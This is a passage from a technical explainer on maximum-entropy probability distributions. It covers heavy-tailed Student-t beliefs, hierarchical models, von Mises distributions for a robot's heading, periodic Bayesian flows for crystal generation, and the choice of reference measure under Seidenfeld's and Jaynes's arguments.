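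The single peak can be the most misleading of these properties. A belief split evenly between two narrow Gaussian peaks at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, has mean 0 and variance 1.01. The Gaussian with the same mean and variance has its highest density, 0.40, at 0, where the original density is less than 10⁻²¹. It assigns 38 per cent probability to values within 0.5 of 0, where the original has less than one in a million, and 29 per cent to values within 0.3 of either peak, where the original has 99.7 per cent. The relative entropy of the original belief from the Gaussian is 1.61 nats, far more than any shortfall in the table.

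The thin tails cause more problems when the learner gets many observations. If a laser takes ten readings a second, errors of more than four standard deviations occur about once every 26 minutes when the errors are Gaussian, but about once every 28 seconds when they follow a Student-t with ν = 5 and the same variance.

Expecting heavy tails also changes how a learner responds to a reading like the one at 7 metres. If the robot keeps its Gaussian belief about position but models the laser's error with that Student-t, conditioning on the reading moves the peak of its belief only from 3 to about 3.4 metres and raises the standard deviation slightly, from 0.50 to 0.53. A large sensor error is then the likeliest explanation of the reading, whereas a Gaussian error model makes errors that large so rare that the robot would conclude its position estimate was wrong.

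Constraining a different function gives a different maximum-entropy distribution. If the average of |x| is known instead of the average of x², and x is measured from a known centre, the result is the Laplace distribution. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, use this freedom in training image models. An earlier method pushes the features, the numbers that a network computes for each image, towards a Gaussian so that the network cannot give every image the same description. Kuang and colleagues object that a Gaussian feature has no chance of being exactly zero, though codes that are mostly zeros have long proved efficient and easy to interpret. Their target distribution puts some probability at exactly zero and follows a maximum-entropy curve over positive values. On CIFAR-100, a standard image-classification test, accuracy fell sharply only when more than about 95 per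 cent of the features were zero. These distributions describe a network's features over many images, not beliefs about an unknown, but in both cases the distribution depends on the constraint, and a designer who wants sparsity has good reason to constrain something other than the variance.

### When the variance is itself uncertain

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the variance exactly, which seldom happens. Brewer (2026), in *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, points out that an expected value is a property of a probability distribution, not of the thing the distribution describes, so it would be unusual to "know" one.

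Suppose the learner thinks the variance is either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability, so the average variance is 1. If we average the two Gaussians, the probability of a value more than four units from the mean is 0.12 per cent, about twenty times what a Gaussian with variance 1 gives. Tail probability rises so steeply with variance that the wide Gaussian adds more than the narrow one removes. Averaging over an uncertain variance always gives heavier tails than a Gaussian with the average variance.

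The usual choice for the precision is a gamma distribution, a one-humped or steadily falling curve on the positive numbers. Averaging the Gaussian over this distribution gives a Student-t, and *Moments of Student's t-distribution* (2019) uses this to work out the Student-t's moments. The parameter ν measures how well the learner knows the precision, and as ν grows the Student-t approaches a Gaussian.

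The gamma distribution is also a maximum-entropy distribution. Park and Bera (2009), in *Maximum entropy autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity model*, list the constraints for the gamma as the average of a positive quantity and the average of its logarithm. So we can get a Student-t by applying maximum entropy twice, once to x for a given precision and once to the precision.

Other constraints on the precision give different tails. *Reconstruction of the superstatistical temperature distribution from single-particle kinetic energies* (2026) deals with systems of particles whose temperature is uncertain. The inverse temperature corresponds to the precision, and the constraints are averages of powers of its logarithm. Constraining the first two powers, with a flat reference measure, gives a lognormal distribution. A Gaussian averaged over lognormal precisions also has heavy tails, but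 all its moments are finite, whereas a Student-t with ν = 5 has no finite fifth moment. Using a Student-t because the variance is uncertain therefore adds an assumption about how it is uncertain.

When the variance is uncertain, a surprising reading changes how much error the learner expects. Suppose the learner knows the mean, and its belief about the next reading is a Student-t with ν = 5 degrees of freedom and scale s. After a reading at distance d from the mean, s² becomes (5s² + d²)/6 and ν becomes 6. A reading at distance s leaves the scale unchanged. A reading at distance 4s multiplies s² by 3.5, so the learner then expects much larger errors.

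#### Hierarchical models as maximum entropy

A model of this kind, with a distribution over the parameters of another distribution, is a *hierarchical model*. Brewer shows that the maximum-entropy justification still holds under a different constraint, even though averaging Gaussians does not generally give a Gaussian.

The argument starts with a quantity T, calculated from the unknowns, that can only be 1, 2 or 3. Fixing the distribution of T means fixing three probabilities. Each probability is the expected value of a function that equals one when T has that value and zero otherwise, so the standard maximum-entropy derivation applies. The maximum-entropy belief is then the reference measure multiplied by a function of T. Brewer extends this result to any number of derived quantities with any range of values.

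If n unknown numbers x₁, …, xₙ share a mean and variance, their joint Gaussian density given those two parameters depends on the numbers only through their sum and their sum of squares. This remains true after averaging over the mean and variance, so the resulting hierarchical belief maximises entropy subject to a fixed joint distribution for the sum and the sum of squares. An ordinary Gaussian maximises entropy when only the expected values of those two sums are fixed.

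Brewer's main example shows why someone might want the stronger constraint. If 100 unknown positive quantities each have an independent uniform distribution from 0 to 100, the belief about each one is vague, but their average is almost certain to be near 50, with a standard deviation of 2.89. If they instead have exponential distributions with a common unknown mean, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from below 0.01 to above 100, the belief about the average is spread out too. The quantities are also no longer independent, so seeing 99 of them gives information about the last.

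How much the theorem adds depends on n. With 100 unknowns, the constraint concerns two sums, and maximising entropy makes all arrangements with the same two sums equally probable. With one unknown, the sum is x itself, so fixing its distribution fixes the whole belief and leaves nothing for entropy maximisation to determine, which is the triviality objection again. Brewer also notes that it is hard to work out directly which function of T gives a desired distribution, so in practice modellers choose a prior for the parameters and accept the resulting distribution of T. The theorem shows what information they have put in but does not justify that choice.

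#### The constraint that gives a Student-t

It is also possible to reach the Student-t in a single step. With centre 0 and scale 1, the logarithm of its density is a constant minus ((ν + 1)/2) ln(1 + x²/ν). The function to constrain is therefore ln(ν + x²), and Park and Bera give the value that its average must have:

average of ln(ν + x²) = ln ν + ψ((ν + 1)/2) − ψ(ν/2)

ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For ν = 5, the average is 1.829 and the multiplier is −3. For ν = 1, the constraint is the one for the Cauchy distribution.

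Park and Bera explain the heavy tails by comparing this function with x². A value of 100 adds 10,000 to a sum of squares but only 9.2 to a sum of ln(5 + x²), so the logarithmic constraint discourages extreme values much less. It also has a practical advantage, because one extreme reading can ruin an estimate of the variance but barely moves the average of the logarithm. But ν appears inside the constrained function, so the modeller has to choose how heavy the tails are before measuring anything. Physicists have the same difficulty with a related heavy-tailed distribution for particle energies. *Quasi-power laws in multiparticle production processes* (2015) derives that distribution from a logarithmic constraint but says that the constraint's physical meaning is not yet clear, beyond its usefulness in getting the right formula.

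The Gaussian result depends on choosing ordinary entropy as the quantity to maximise, as well as on fixing the mean and variance. The *Rényi entropy* of order q, ln(∫ p(x)^q dx)/(1 − q), tends to ordinary entropy as q approaches 1, but other values of q give different distributions. *A class of Rényi information estimators for multidimensional densities* (Leonenko, Pronzato and Savani, 2008) describes the distribution that maximises it for a given covariance. For a single unknown and q between 1/3 and 1, the maximiser is a Student-t with ν = 2/(1 − q) − 1 degrees of freedom, so q = 2/3 gives ν = 5. For q above 1, the maximiser is a single-peaked density that falls to zero at a finite distance from the mean.

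### Other routes to a Gaussian

Many Gaussians in machine learning have nothing to do with maximum entropy. TU Berlin's *The Multivariate Gaussian Distribution* gives engineers three reasons to use them: the central limit theorem, maximum entropy, and the fact that Gaussians stay Gaussian under linear transformations and conditioning. The third reason is convenience, and it explains why the robot's update took two lines of arithmetic. Large samples are another reason to use Gaussians for beliefs about parameters.

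The central limit theorem concerns how a quantity arises. A sum of many independent effects with finite variances, none of which dominates, is approximately Gaussian. Thermal noise in a sensor is an example. The theorem applies whether or not anyone knows the individual effects. Knowing only the mean and variance of the total does not guarantee that it is close to Gaussian, because a single large effect might account for most of it. The approximation is also more reliable near the middle than in the tails. The sum of twelve independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, has a variance of 1 and looks nearly Gaussian, but the probability that it lies more than four standard deviations from its mean is 0.0017 per cent, about a quarter of the Gaussian figure.

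By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, a Bayesian belief over a model's parameters approaches a Gaussian as observations accumulate. The Gaussian is centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and its variance shrinks in proportion to one over the number of observations. The theorem requires a model that is smooth in its parameters and contains the true distribution, a fixed number of parameters whose values the data can distinguish, and a prior that does not rule out the true values. Here the Gaussian approximates a belief that the learner could in principle calculate exactly.

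Suppose a robot has found a door open on 9 of 10 visits and must estimate how often it is open. The Gaussian approximation has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.095, so it gives a 15 per cent probability to the door being open more than 100 per cent of the time, which is impossible. After 900 open doors in 1,000 visits, the standard deviation is 0.0095, and 100 per cent is more than ten standard deviations above the mean. A maximum-entropy Gaussian does not become more accurate with data in this way, because it is exact for its constraints whether they came from ten visits or a thousand.

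Neural networks break some of the theorem's conditions. They often have more weights than training examples, and swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Different weight settings therefore fit the data equally well, and the exact belief has many peaks. A Gaussian can still describe the belief around one peak, but more data will not merge the peaks.

When a Gaussian's predictions fail, the reason for using it suggests what to check. If the laser's errors were expected to be Gaussian because they were sums of small effects, an engineer should look for one large effect, such as people walking past. If the Gaussian was a large-sample approximation, the sample may be too small or the model wrong. If it came from maximum entropy, a constraint may be missing.

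## Angles and directions: the von Mises family

The mean and variance that gave a Gaussian belief about position do not work for the robot's heading. Two compass readings of 350° and 10° are both close to north, but their ordinary average is 180°, due south, and their standard deviation is 170°. Writing the first reading as −10° describes the same direction but changes the average to 0° and the standard deviation to 10°. The mean and variance therefore depend on where the numbering of the circle starts.

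The usual remedy is to treat each heading as an arrow of length one and average the arrows. An arrow at angle θ has coordinates cos θ and sin θ. For 350° and 10° the average cosine is 0.985 and the average sine is 0, which gives an arrow of length 0.985 pointing north. In general, if the average cosine is C and the average sine is S,

R = √(C² + S²), with C = R cos μ and S = R sin μ

The angle μ is the *mean direction*, and R is the *mean resultant length*. The same definitions apply to data and to beliefs. For example, *Compositional Periodic Spline Approximation for Circular Density Data in Bayes Spaces* (2026) uses them for a month of wind directions at an airport.

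R is 1 if every arrow points the same way and 0 if the arrows cancel out, which can happen even when they aren't evenly spread. A robot that gives probability 1/2 to facing each end of the corridor has R = 0 and no mean direction, even though it has narrowed its heading to two possibilities.

### Deriving the density

The constraints are that the expected cosine is C and the expected sine is S. By the general derivation, the maximum-entropy belief is

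p(θ) = exp(λ₁ cos θ + λ₂ sin θ) / Z

We can write the two multipliers as λ₁ = κ cos μ and λ₂ = κ sin μ. Since cos θ cos μ + sin θ sin μ = cos(θ − μ), the density becomes

p(θ) = exp[κ cos(θ − μ)] / [2π I₀(κ)]

This is the von Mises distribution. I₀(κ), a modified Bessel function, is the average of exp(κ cos θ) around the circle. It has no simpler formula, but standard software calculates it.

The derivative of ln Z with respect to κ is the expected value of cos(θ − μ), which is R. This gives the equation that connects κ to the constraint:

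R = I₁(κ) / I₀(κ)

I₁(κ) is the average of cos θ exp(κ cos θ) around the circle. The ratio I₁(κ)/I₀(κ), which equals R, rises steadily from 0 towards 1 as κ grows, so each R with 0 ≤ R < 1 corresponds to exactly one κ. The circle has a finite length, unlike the real line, so a learner with no facts still has a maximum-entropy belief, the uniform distribution.

| R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
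| κ | 0 | 1.16 | 2.87 | 5.30 | 50.2 |

For R = 0.8, the belief has an entropy of 1.02 nats, compared with 1.84 for a uniform belief. The density at the mean direction is about 310 times the density in the opposite direction.

Near R = 1, a small change in R makes a large change in κ, so κ is hard to estimate from a few readings. The two compass readings above give κ = 33, and two identical readings would give an infinite κ. *Estimating the concentration parameter of a von Mises distribution* (Marrelec and Giron, 2021) compares twelve estimators of κ on simulated data. The estimators mostly agreed for 16 or more observations and varied widely for two or four. In one test with two observations and a true κ of 1, 999 of the 1,000 estimates were off by less than 1, and the other was off by 372 million.

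### What the constraint fixes

In the shorter January paper, Caraffa describes the von Mises distribution as the maximum-entropy belief "under constraints on mean direction and concentration". If concentration means κ, this reverses the roles, because the constraint fixes μ and R, and κ is the multiplier that enforces it.

Every belief about an angle has an R, including that of the robot that may be facing either end of the corridor, but only a von Mises belief has a κ in this sense. The condition "κ = 4" therefore cannot pick one belief out of all the possible ones. Part of the confusion comes from the vocabulary, since R is itself often called the concentration parameter, according to *Effect of sampling on the descriptive distributions of correlated random walks* (2026). On that reading, Caraffa's sentence is correct. Mixing up the two numbers gives a very different belief. For example,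 a von Mises distribution with κ = 0.8 has an R of only 0.37.

Fixing the mean direction μ without R does not work either. Beliefs that lean towards μ more and more weakly have entropy approaching that of the uniform distribution. But the uniform distribution has no mean direction, so it does not satisfy the constraint, and no belief that does satisfy it has maximum entropy.

### Limits, and directions in more dimensions

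At κ = 0 the von Mises distribution is uniform. When κ is large, nearly all the probability lies close to μ, where cos(θ − μ) is approximately 1 − (θ − μ)²/2. The exponent is then approximately a constant minus κ(θ − μ)²/2, so the distribution is close to a Gaussian with variance 1/κ in squared radians. *Localization Algorithm with Circular Representation in 2D* (2018) represents a robot's belief about its heading as a von Mises distribution and uses this approximation to convert to and from a Gaussian. At κ = 4 the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 29°, and the von Mises distribution has a root-mean-square deviation of 31°. At κ = 1 the figures are 57° and 73°, so the approximation is poor for vague beliefs.

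The von Mises distribution can also be derived without using entropy. Suppose a learner has a Gaussian belief about the two coordinates of an arrow's tip, centred at distance d from the origin, with variance σ² in each coordinate and no correlation. Conditioning on the arrow having length one then gives a von Mises belief about its direction, with κ = d/σ².

A direction in space is an arrow with three coordinates, and fixing the average of each gives the *von Mises–Fisher distribution*. Its density is proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where x is the unknown arrow, μ is the mean direction, also an arrow of length one, and μ·x is the cosine of the angle between them. The formula is the same in any number of dimensions, but the relation between R and κ changes. An R of 0.8 corresponds to κ = 2.87 on a circle, 5.0 on an ordinary sphere, and about 1,700 for arrows with 768 coordinates, a common size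 for the vectors inside a language model. In high dimensions nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to μ, so concentrating the belief around μ takes a much larger κ.

This makes κ hard to compare between models of different sizes. *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias* (2025) uses R and κ to measure how closely a set of vectors point the same way, and notes that the two give similar results for vectors of the same dimension. Some networks also output a κ to indicate their own uncertainty, including the system for predicting group behaviour in *SphUnc* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026).

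### Updating by adding arrows

Suppose the robot has a von Mises belief about its heading with mean μ₁ and concentration κ₁, and a landmark sensor with von Mises errors of concentration κ₂ reports the heading μ₂. Conditioning multiplies the two densities, so the exponents add:

κ₁ cos(θ − μ₁) + κ₂ cos(θ − μ₂)

The sum of two cosine waves with the same period is another cosine wave, so the new belief is again von Mises. To find it, we draw the old belief as an arrow of length κ₁ pointing towards μ₁ and the reading as an arrow of length κ₂ pointing towards μ₂, and add the arrows. If the two directions differ by an angle Δ, the new concentration is

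κ = √(κ₁² + κ₂² + 2κ₁κ₂ cos Δ)

With κ₁ = κ₂ = 4, the result depends heavily on how well the reading agrees with the belief:

| Difference Δ | New κ | New R | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 8 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| 90° | 5.66 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| 120° | 4 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| 150° | 2.07 | 0.71 | 1.24 |
| 180° | 0 | 0 | 1.84 |

The robot's belief started with an entropy of 0.81 nats. A reading 120° from its estimate leaves it exactly as uncertain as before, and one 150° away makes it less certain. A reading in the opposite direction leaves it with a uniform belief over all directions. With Gaussian beliefs and fixed sensor noise, combining two estimates of precision 4 always gives a precision of 8, however far apart they are.

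The difference comes from the shape of the log density. A Gaussian's log density curves downwards by the same amount everywhere, so every reading sharpens the belief equally. A von Mises log density is a cosine wave, which curves downwards near its peak and upwards on the far side of the circle. A reading more than 90° from the current estimate therefore flattens the belief there. The robot loses certainty when cos Δ is below −κ₂/(2κ₁), which means beyond 120° for equal concentrations and beyond 97° if the reading has a quarter of the belief's concentration.

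Such readings should be rare: if the robot's belief and its sensor model are both right, and each has a concentration of 4, only about 1 per cent of readings will be more than 120° from the belief's mean direction. When κ₁ and κ₂ are large and the directions are close, cos Δ is nearly 1 and the concentrations add almost exactly as precisions do. For example, two concentrations of 100 with directions 10° apart combine to give 199.2.

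Research on perception has long used this rule. Murray and Morgenstern (2010), in *Cue combination on the circle and the sphere*, worked out how an ideal observer should combine several clues to a direction, and pointed out that the result can be less certain than any of the clues alone. *A model of cue integration as vector summation in the insect brain* uses the same formula for the combined concentration. Kutschireiter, Basnak and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian inference in ring attractor networks*, modelled the neurons that track which way an animal's head is pointing. These neurons form a ring, with a bump of activity at the estimated heading. The bump's height represents κ, so it grows after confirming evidence and shrinks after strongly conflicting evidence, whereas in a conventional model it always returns to the same height. Their model was consistently more accurate than the conventional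 one.

The drop in certainty is sensible, but the new mean direction may not be. If two equally strong arrows are 150° apart, their sum points midway between them, 75° from both, so the robot's best guess is a heading that neither its earlier belief nor the landmark supported. If the most likely explanation is that one of the two is wrong, the belief should have two peaks, but a von Mises distribution has at most one.

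### Generating crystals with von Mises beliefs

*A Periodic Bayesian Flow for Material Generation* (2025) uses this update in a generative model of crystals. A crystal consists of a small cell of atoms that repeats in all directions, and three numbers between 0 and 1 give each atom's position in the cell. Because the cell repeats, 0.99 is right next to 0.01, so these coordinates behave like angles.

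The model is a *Bayesian flow network*. During training, it starts with an uninformative belief about every coordinate and updates that belief by conditioning on noisy copies of the true value, one at a time. A neural network learns to predict the true crystal from the current belief. To generate a new crystal, the model conditions on noisy copies of the network's prediction instead.

In the original, Gaussian version, the precision after any given step depends only on the noise levels, so the step number indicates how certain the belief is. In the von Mises version, the concentration depends on how closely the noisy copies happen to align, so two beliefs at the same step can have very different concentrations. The designers therefore feed the logarithm of the concentration to the network. They also cannot use a formula to jump to a later step, but since the updates are only arrow additions,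 they draw all the noisy copies at once and add them up. This was about four times as fast as updating step by step.

They tested the model on MP-20, a set of 45,231 stable inorganic materials. The model predicts a crystal's structure from the types of atom it contains, and the match rate is the share of predictions that agree with the true structure within a set tolerance.

| Model | Match rate on MP-20 |
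|---|---|
| Periodic Bayesian flow | 64.35% |
| Same, with the step number instead of the concentration | 52.16% |
| Same, with a hand-designed noise schedule | 49.76% |
| Same, with the original Gaussian flow for coordinates | 6.17% |
| FlowMM (an earlier model) | 61.39% |
| DiffCSP (an earlier model) | 51.49% |

With only 10 passes through the network, the periodic model still reached 60.02 per cent, whereas DiffCSP needed 2,000 passes for its 51.49.

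The fall to 6.17 per cent is strong evidence that treating periodic coordinates as points on a line is a bad mistake. The results are much weaker evidence for the von Mises family over other distributions on a circle, since no variant used a different one. The designers chose the family because conditioning a von Mises belief on a von Mises reading gives another von Mises belief, not because of its entropy. The noise schedule mattered slightly more than the concentration input, so careful engineering explains a good part of the final score.

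### Other averages give other families

Instead of the average arrow, we can fix the average squared distance from the centre, measured along the arc. The resulting distribution, which Coeurjolly and Le Bihan (2010) discuss in *Geodesic Normal distribution on the circle*, is a Gaussian cut off at the point opposite its centre. A von Mises belief with R = 0.8 has a root-mean-square arc of 39°. If that arc is the known fact, the cut-off Gaussian has the higher entropy, 1.035 nats against 1.023 for the von Mises. The von Mises has the higher entropy when R = 0.8 is the known fact, 1.023 nats against 1.016 for the cut-off Gaussian.

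Jaćimović (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Probability Distributions on Spheres with Fixed Mean Busemann Function*, calls the von Mises distribution the "routine answer" for a circle, but objects that there are several reasonable ways to define a mean on a circle or sphere. The average arrow comes from Euclidean geometry. Jaćimović instead uses hyperbolic geometry, in which distances inside the disc stretch towards the edge, which is infinitely far from every point inside.

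The construction starts with a reference point inside the circle, at distance r from the centre in direction Φ. The constrained function is

ln [(1 − r²) / (1 + r² − 2r cos(θ − Φ))]

This is the *Busemann function*. It measures how much closer the reference point is than the centre to the point θ on the edge, in a sense that makes the comparison meaningful even though both distances are infinite. The denominator is the ordinary squared distance from θ to the reference point. Fixing the average of this function gives a density proportional to

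(1 + r² − 2r cos(θ − Φ))^(−λ)

where λ is the multiplier. Statisticians already knew this as the Jones–Pewsey family, a flexible model for circular data. With λ = 1 it is the *wrapped Cauchy* distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails and whose R equals r. With λ = −1 it is the *cardioid*, a uniform density plus a single cosine wave. The von Mises distribution is a limiting case, in which r shrinks to zero while λ grows so that 2λr stays equal to κ. (The paper omits the factor of two.)

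The reference point is part of the function, so the modeller has to choose it before measuring any average, as with ν in the Student-t constraint. With r = 0.8, the wrapped Cauchy appears only if the average is exactly 1.02. An average of −1.02 gives a uniform belief, and other values give other members of the family. It is hard to see how a robot would know such an average, whereas it can calculate an average arrow from its compass readings without choosing anything first. Still, Jaćimović shows that "the maximum-entropy distribution on a circle" is an incomplete description unless we specify which average is fixed.

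The choice matters in practice because beliefs with the same average arrow can differ a lot in the tails. The wrapped normal in this table is a Gaussian wrapped around the circle.

| Belief with R = 0.8 | Entropy (nats) | Within 10° of the mean | More than 90° from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Mises | 1.023 | 22% | 2.8% |
| Wrapped normal | 1.016 | 21% | 1.9% |
| Wrapped Cauchy | 0.816 | 42% | 7.0% |

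A wrapped Cauchy belief also responds differently to a reading that conflicts with it. Suppose the robot's belief and its sensor's errors are both wrapped Cauchy with R = 0.8, and a reading is 150° from the current estimate. Conditioning on the reading gives two peaks, one within half a degree of the old estimate and the other within half a degree of the reading. The density midway between them is about a twelfth of the density at the peaks. If a sensor sometimes reports a completely wrong landmark, this behaviour is a good reason to prefer the wrapped Cauchy, even though it has less entropy than the von Mises for the same R.

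### The wrapped normal and a turning robot

A *wrapped normal* distribution takes a Gaussian on the line and adds the densities at all points that land on the same angle. *Robust measures of dispersion for circular data with an anomaly detection rule* (2026) presents it, along with the von Mises, as a widely used model for single-peaked distributions of angles. If the Gaussian has variance σ² in squared radians, then R = exp(−σ²/2).

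The wrapped normal describes an angle that drifts at random. Suppose the robot's gyroscope has a random error whose variance grows by 100 squared degrees a minute. After ten minutes without a landmark, the standard deviation is 32° and R is 0.86. After an hour, R is 0.40. The wrapped normal arises here from how the error builds up, not from maximising entropy. Many generative models for crystals use it because they blur atom positions with this kind of random drift. Its density is an infinite sum that programs have to truncate, and *A Periodic Bayesian Flow for Material Generation* gives this as a possible source of bias. In practice, a few terms are usually enough.

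On the line, a robot's Gaussian belief stays Gaussian both when the robot conditions on a reading and when it moves with Gaussian noise. On the circle, von Mises beliefs keep their form only under conditioning, and wrapped normal beliefs only under added noise. A robot that alternates between turning and sighting landmarks therefore needs an approximation to keep its belief in either family.

Maximum entropy gives the robot a way to keep its belief von Mises after a noisy turn. If the robot starts with a von Mises belief with κ = 4 and makes a turn whose error has a standard deviation of 20°, the error multiplies R by 0.94, reducing it from 0.864 to 0.812. The robot can keep only this R and the new mean direction, and adopt the von Mises belief that matches them, which has κ = 3.0. The exact belief has a smaller relative entropy to this von Mises belief than to any other. Kutschireiter and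 colleagues use a related method, projection filtering, to keep their model's belief von Mises as the animal turns. The approximation works well while the exact belief has a single peak. It fails when the robot is equally likely to be facing either end of the corridor, because R is then zero and the matching von Mises belief is uniform.

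## The choice of reference measure

The Gaussian and von Mises beliefs derived so far use a reference measure that gives equal weight to equal lengths or equal angles. This choice seems natural for the robot's position and heading, but it needs justification for many other quantities, because equal lengths in one coordinate can be unequal in another, and differential entropy depends on the coordinate.

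A change of units adds the same constant to the entropy of every belief, so the belief with the most entropy stays the same. A nonlinear change of coordinate can change which belief has the most entropy. If y is a smooth increasing function of x, the entropy of a belief about y is its entropy about x plus the average of ln(dy/dx) under that belief, and this average varies from belief to belief.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld (1986), in *Entropy and Uncertainty*, illustrates the problem with a number x between 0 and 1 and its cube, z = x³. Suppose x is the side of a cubical crate in metres, so that z is its volume. If a robot knows only that the side is at most one metre, the maximum-entropy belief about the side is uniform. But the robot also knows that the volume is at most one cubic metre, and the maximum-entropy belief about the volume is uniform too. The two beliefs contradict each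 other:

| Belief | Entropy about x (nats) | Entropy about z (nats) | Probability that the side is under 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over the side | 0 | −0.90 | 0.5 |
| Uniform over the volume | −0.43 | 0 | 0.125 |

Each belief wins in its own coordinate, although the robot's information is the same in both.

### Entropy relative to a measure

Jaynes thought the fault lay in the formula. Shannon's theorem, which singles out entropy as a measure of information, applies only to a discrete list of possibilities, and nobody had derived the integral version from it. So Jaynes started with a discrete list and let the points become denser. The limit is

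−∫ p(x) ln [p(x)/m(x)] dx

where m(x) is proportional to the density of the points. This is minus the relative entropy of p from m, so maximising it means minimising relative entropy from the reference measure. A change of coordinate multiplies p and m by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. The maximum-entropy belief, its multipliers and Z therefore come out the same in every coordinate.

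Somebody has to choose m first. Of a thousand points spaced evenly along the side of the crate, 500 have sides under half a metre. If the points are spaced evenly in volume, only 125 do. When the robot knows only the range, its maximum-entropy belief is m itself, scaled to add up to one. The choice of m matters less when the constraints are tight. If the robot knows that the side has mean 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of one centimetre, both measures give almost the same belief, because neither varies much over so short a range. The lecture notes *Topics in Applied Mathematics and Nonlinear Waves* (2019) conclude that choosing this starting distribution is the only real issue in applying the principle, which is too strong for such cases.

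### One mean, two families

When the constraints are loose, the reference measure can change the family of the distribution as well as its details. Suppose a robot has to form a belief about the number n of people it will meet in the next hour, and the only constraint is that the mean is two. With equal weights on 0, 1, 2 and so on, the maximum-entropy belief is *geometric*, so each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, here two thirds. With weights 1/n!, it is a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events.

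| Belief with mean 2 | Variance | Probability of meeting nobody | Probability of meeting eight or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric (equal weights) | 6 | 33% | 3.9% |
| Poisson (weights 1/n!) | 2 | 14% | 0.11% |

Neumaier and Westra, who give the Poisson case, point out that a supposedly uninformative reference measure can carry a lot of information. Here, that information is which possibilities count as equal. If we divide the hour into N very short slots, each with room for at most one arrival, there are about Nⁿ/n! ways to place n arrivals. The Lagrange multiplier absorbs the factor Nⁿ, so weighting the arrangements equally amounts to weighting the totals by 1/n!. Jaynes treats repeated trials the same way. Maximising entropy over all sequences of successes and failures, with the expected number of successes fixed, gives independent trials and therefore a binomial distribution for the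 total.

Two reference measures lead to the same belief when the constraints fix the average of the log of their ratio. For example, if the robot also knew the average of ln(n!), equal weights and weights of 1/n! would give the same belief, because the multiplier on ln(n!) can make up the difference.

If the reference measure can be chosen freely, the maximum-entropy principle is as empty as it is when the constraints can be chosen freely. In *Prior Measure for Nonextensive Entropy*, Brouers and Sotolongo-Costa obtain a heavy-tailed distribution from ordinary entropy by choosing a suitable measure. This explains the heavy tails only if there is an independent reason to choose that measure.

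### Splitting a possibility in two

A finite list of possibilities might seem safe, since equal weights look like the obvious choice. Seidenfeld proved that the maximum-entropy answer can depend on how finely the learner divides up the possibilities, even when the same constraints hold in every version. (His results on updating beliefs are a separate matter.)

Jaynes's die, with its average of 4.5, can illustrate the effect. The two, the three and the six look different after a quarter turn, while the one, the four and the five do not. A camera that notices this distinguishes nine outcomes instead of six. The average number of spots is still 4.5, but the maximum-entropy belief over the nine outcomes gives different probabilities to the faces:

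| Spots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six outcomes | .054 | .079 | .114 | .165 | .240 | .347 |
| Nine outcomes | .041 | .113 | .158 | .110 | .153 | .426 |

The probability of a six has risen from 0.35 to 0.43, even though the camera has no new information about how the die is loaded. Seidenfeld concluded that maximum entropy has the same problems as Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to distinguish.

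A reference measure that gives the two looks of a six the combined weight of one face restores the original probabilities. They also return if the camera distinguishes all four quarter turns of every face, because each face then has four outcomes. But choosing the measure this way relies on knowing that a die's loading has nothing to do with how the die is turned, and that knowledge comes from the geometry of dice, not from the entropy.

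### Fixing the measure by symmetry

In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes proposed to get the measure from knowledge of this kind. He starts from the consistency requirement that we assign the same probabilities in two problems where we have the same information. If a transformation turns a problem into one that looks the same to us, the measure must keep its form under that transformation. Jaynes asks for indifference between whole problems, whereas Laplace's principle asks for indifference between events, which Jaynes considered a matter of unreliable intuition.

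The robot's heading is the clearest case. If no direction is special, turning the compass dial by an angle b leaves the problem unchanged, so m(θ) = m(θ + b) for every b. Only a constant satisfies this. The circle has a finite length, so the constant can be scaled to 1/(2π), which gives a proper probability distribution. The uniform measure behind the von Mises distribution is therefore well justified if no direction is special, but this justification doesn't apply if, for example, the robot already knows it is probably facing along the corridor.

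Symmetry can also settle an ambiguity that Neumaier and Westra raise against the maximum-entropy principle. Suppose x is non-negative and its mean square is 1. A uniform reference measure on x gives a half-Gaussian with density √(2/π) exp(−x²/2), and the probability that x is below 0.5 is 38 per cent. A uniform measure on x² gives the density 2x exp(−x²), and the probability falls to 22 per cent. If x is a robot's distance from its charger in a narrow corridor, the measure should not change when positions shift along the corridor, so it is uniform in x. On an open floor, the measure should not change under shifts or rotations, so it is proportional to area. The area within distance x of the charger is πx², which makes the measure uniform in x².

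For a scale, such as the size σ of a sensor's errors, Jaynes requires that a change of units make no difference. This gives m(σ) proportional to 1/σ, which is a uniform measure on ln σ. It would also settle the dispute over the crate, because a measure that is uniform in the logarithm of the side is also uniform in the logarithm of the volume. But the one-metre limit breaks the symmetry, and even with that limit the measure has an infinite total, because the crate could be arbitrarily small.

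For a probability of success θ, such as the chance that a sample of an unlabelled chemical will dissolve, Jaynes derives a less familiar measure. He imagines a crowd whose members have heard conflicting reports and then all receive the same new evidence. Bayes's theorem multiplies each person's odds by the same factor. If the crowd as a whole is completely ignorant, the spread of opinion should be the same afterwards, which makes the measure proportional to 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. When one sample dissolves, nearly all the weight moves to θ = 1, which matches a chemist's hunch that the rest will dissolve too. After the same observation, a uniform distribution over θ gives the next sample only a two-thirds chance of dissolving. On Jaynes's account, the uniform distribution describes someone who has already seen one success and one failure.

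### Where symmetry runs out

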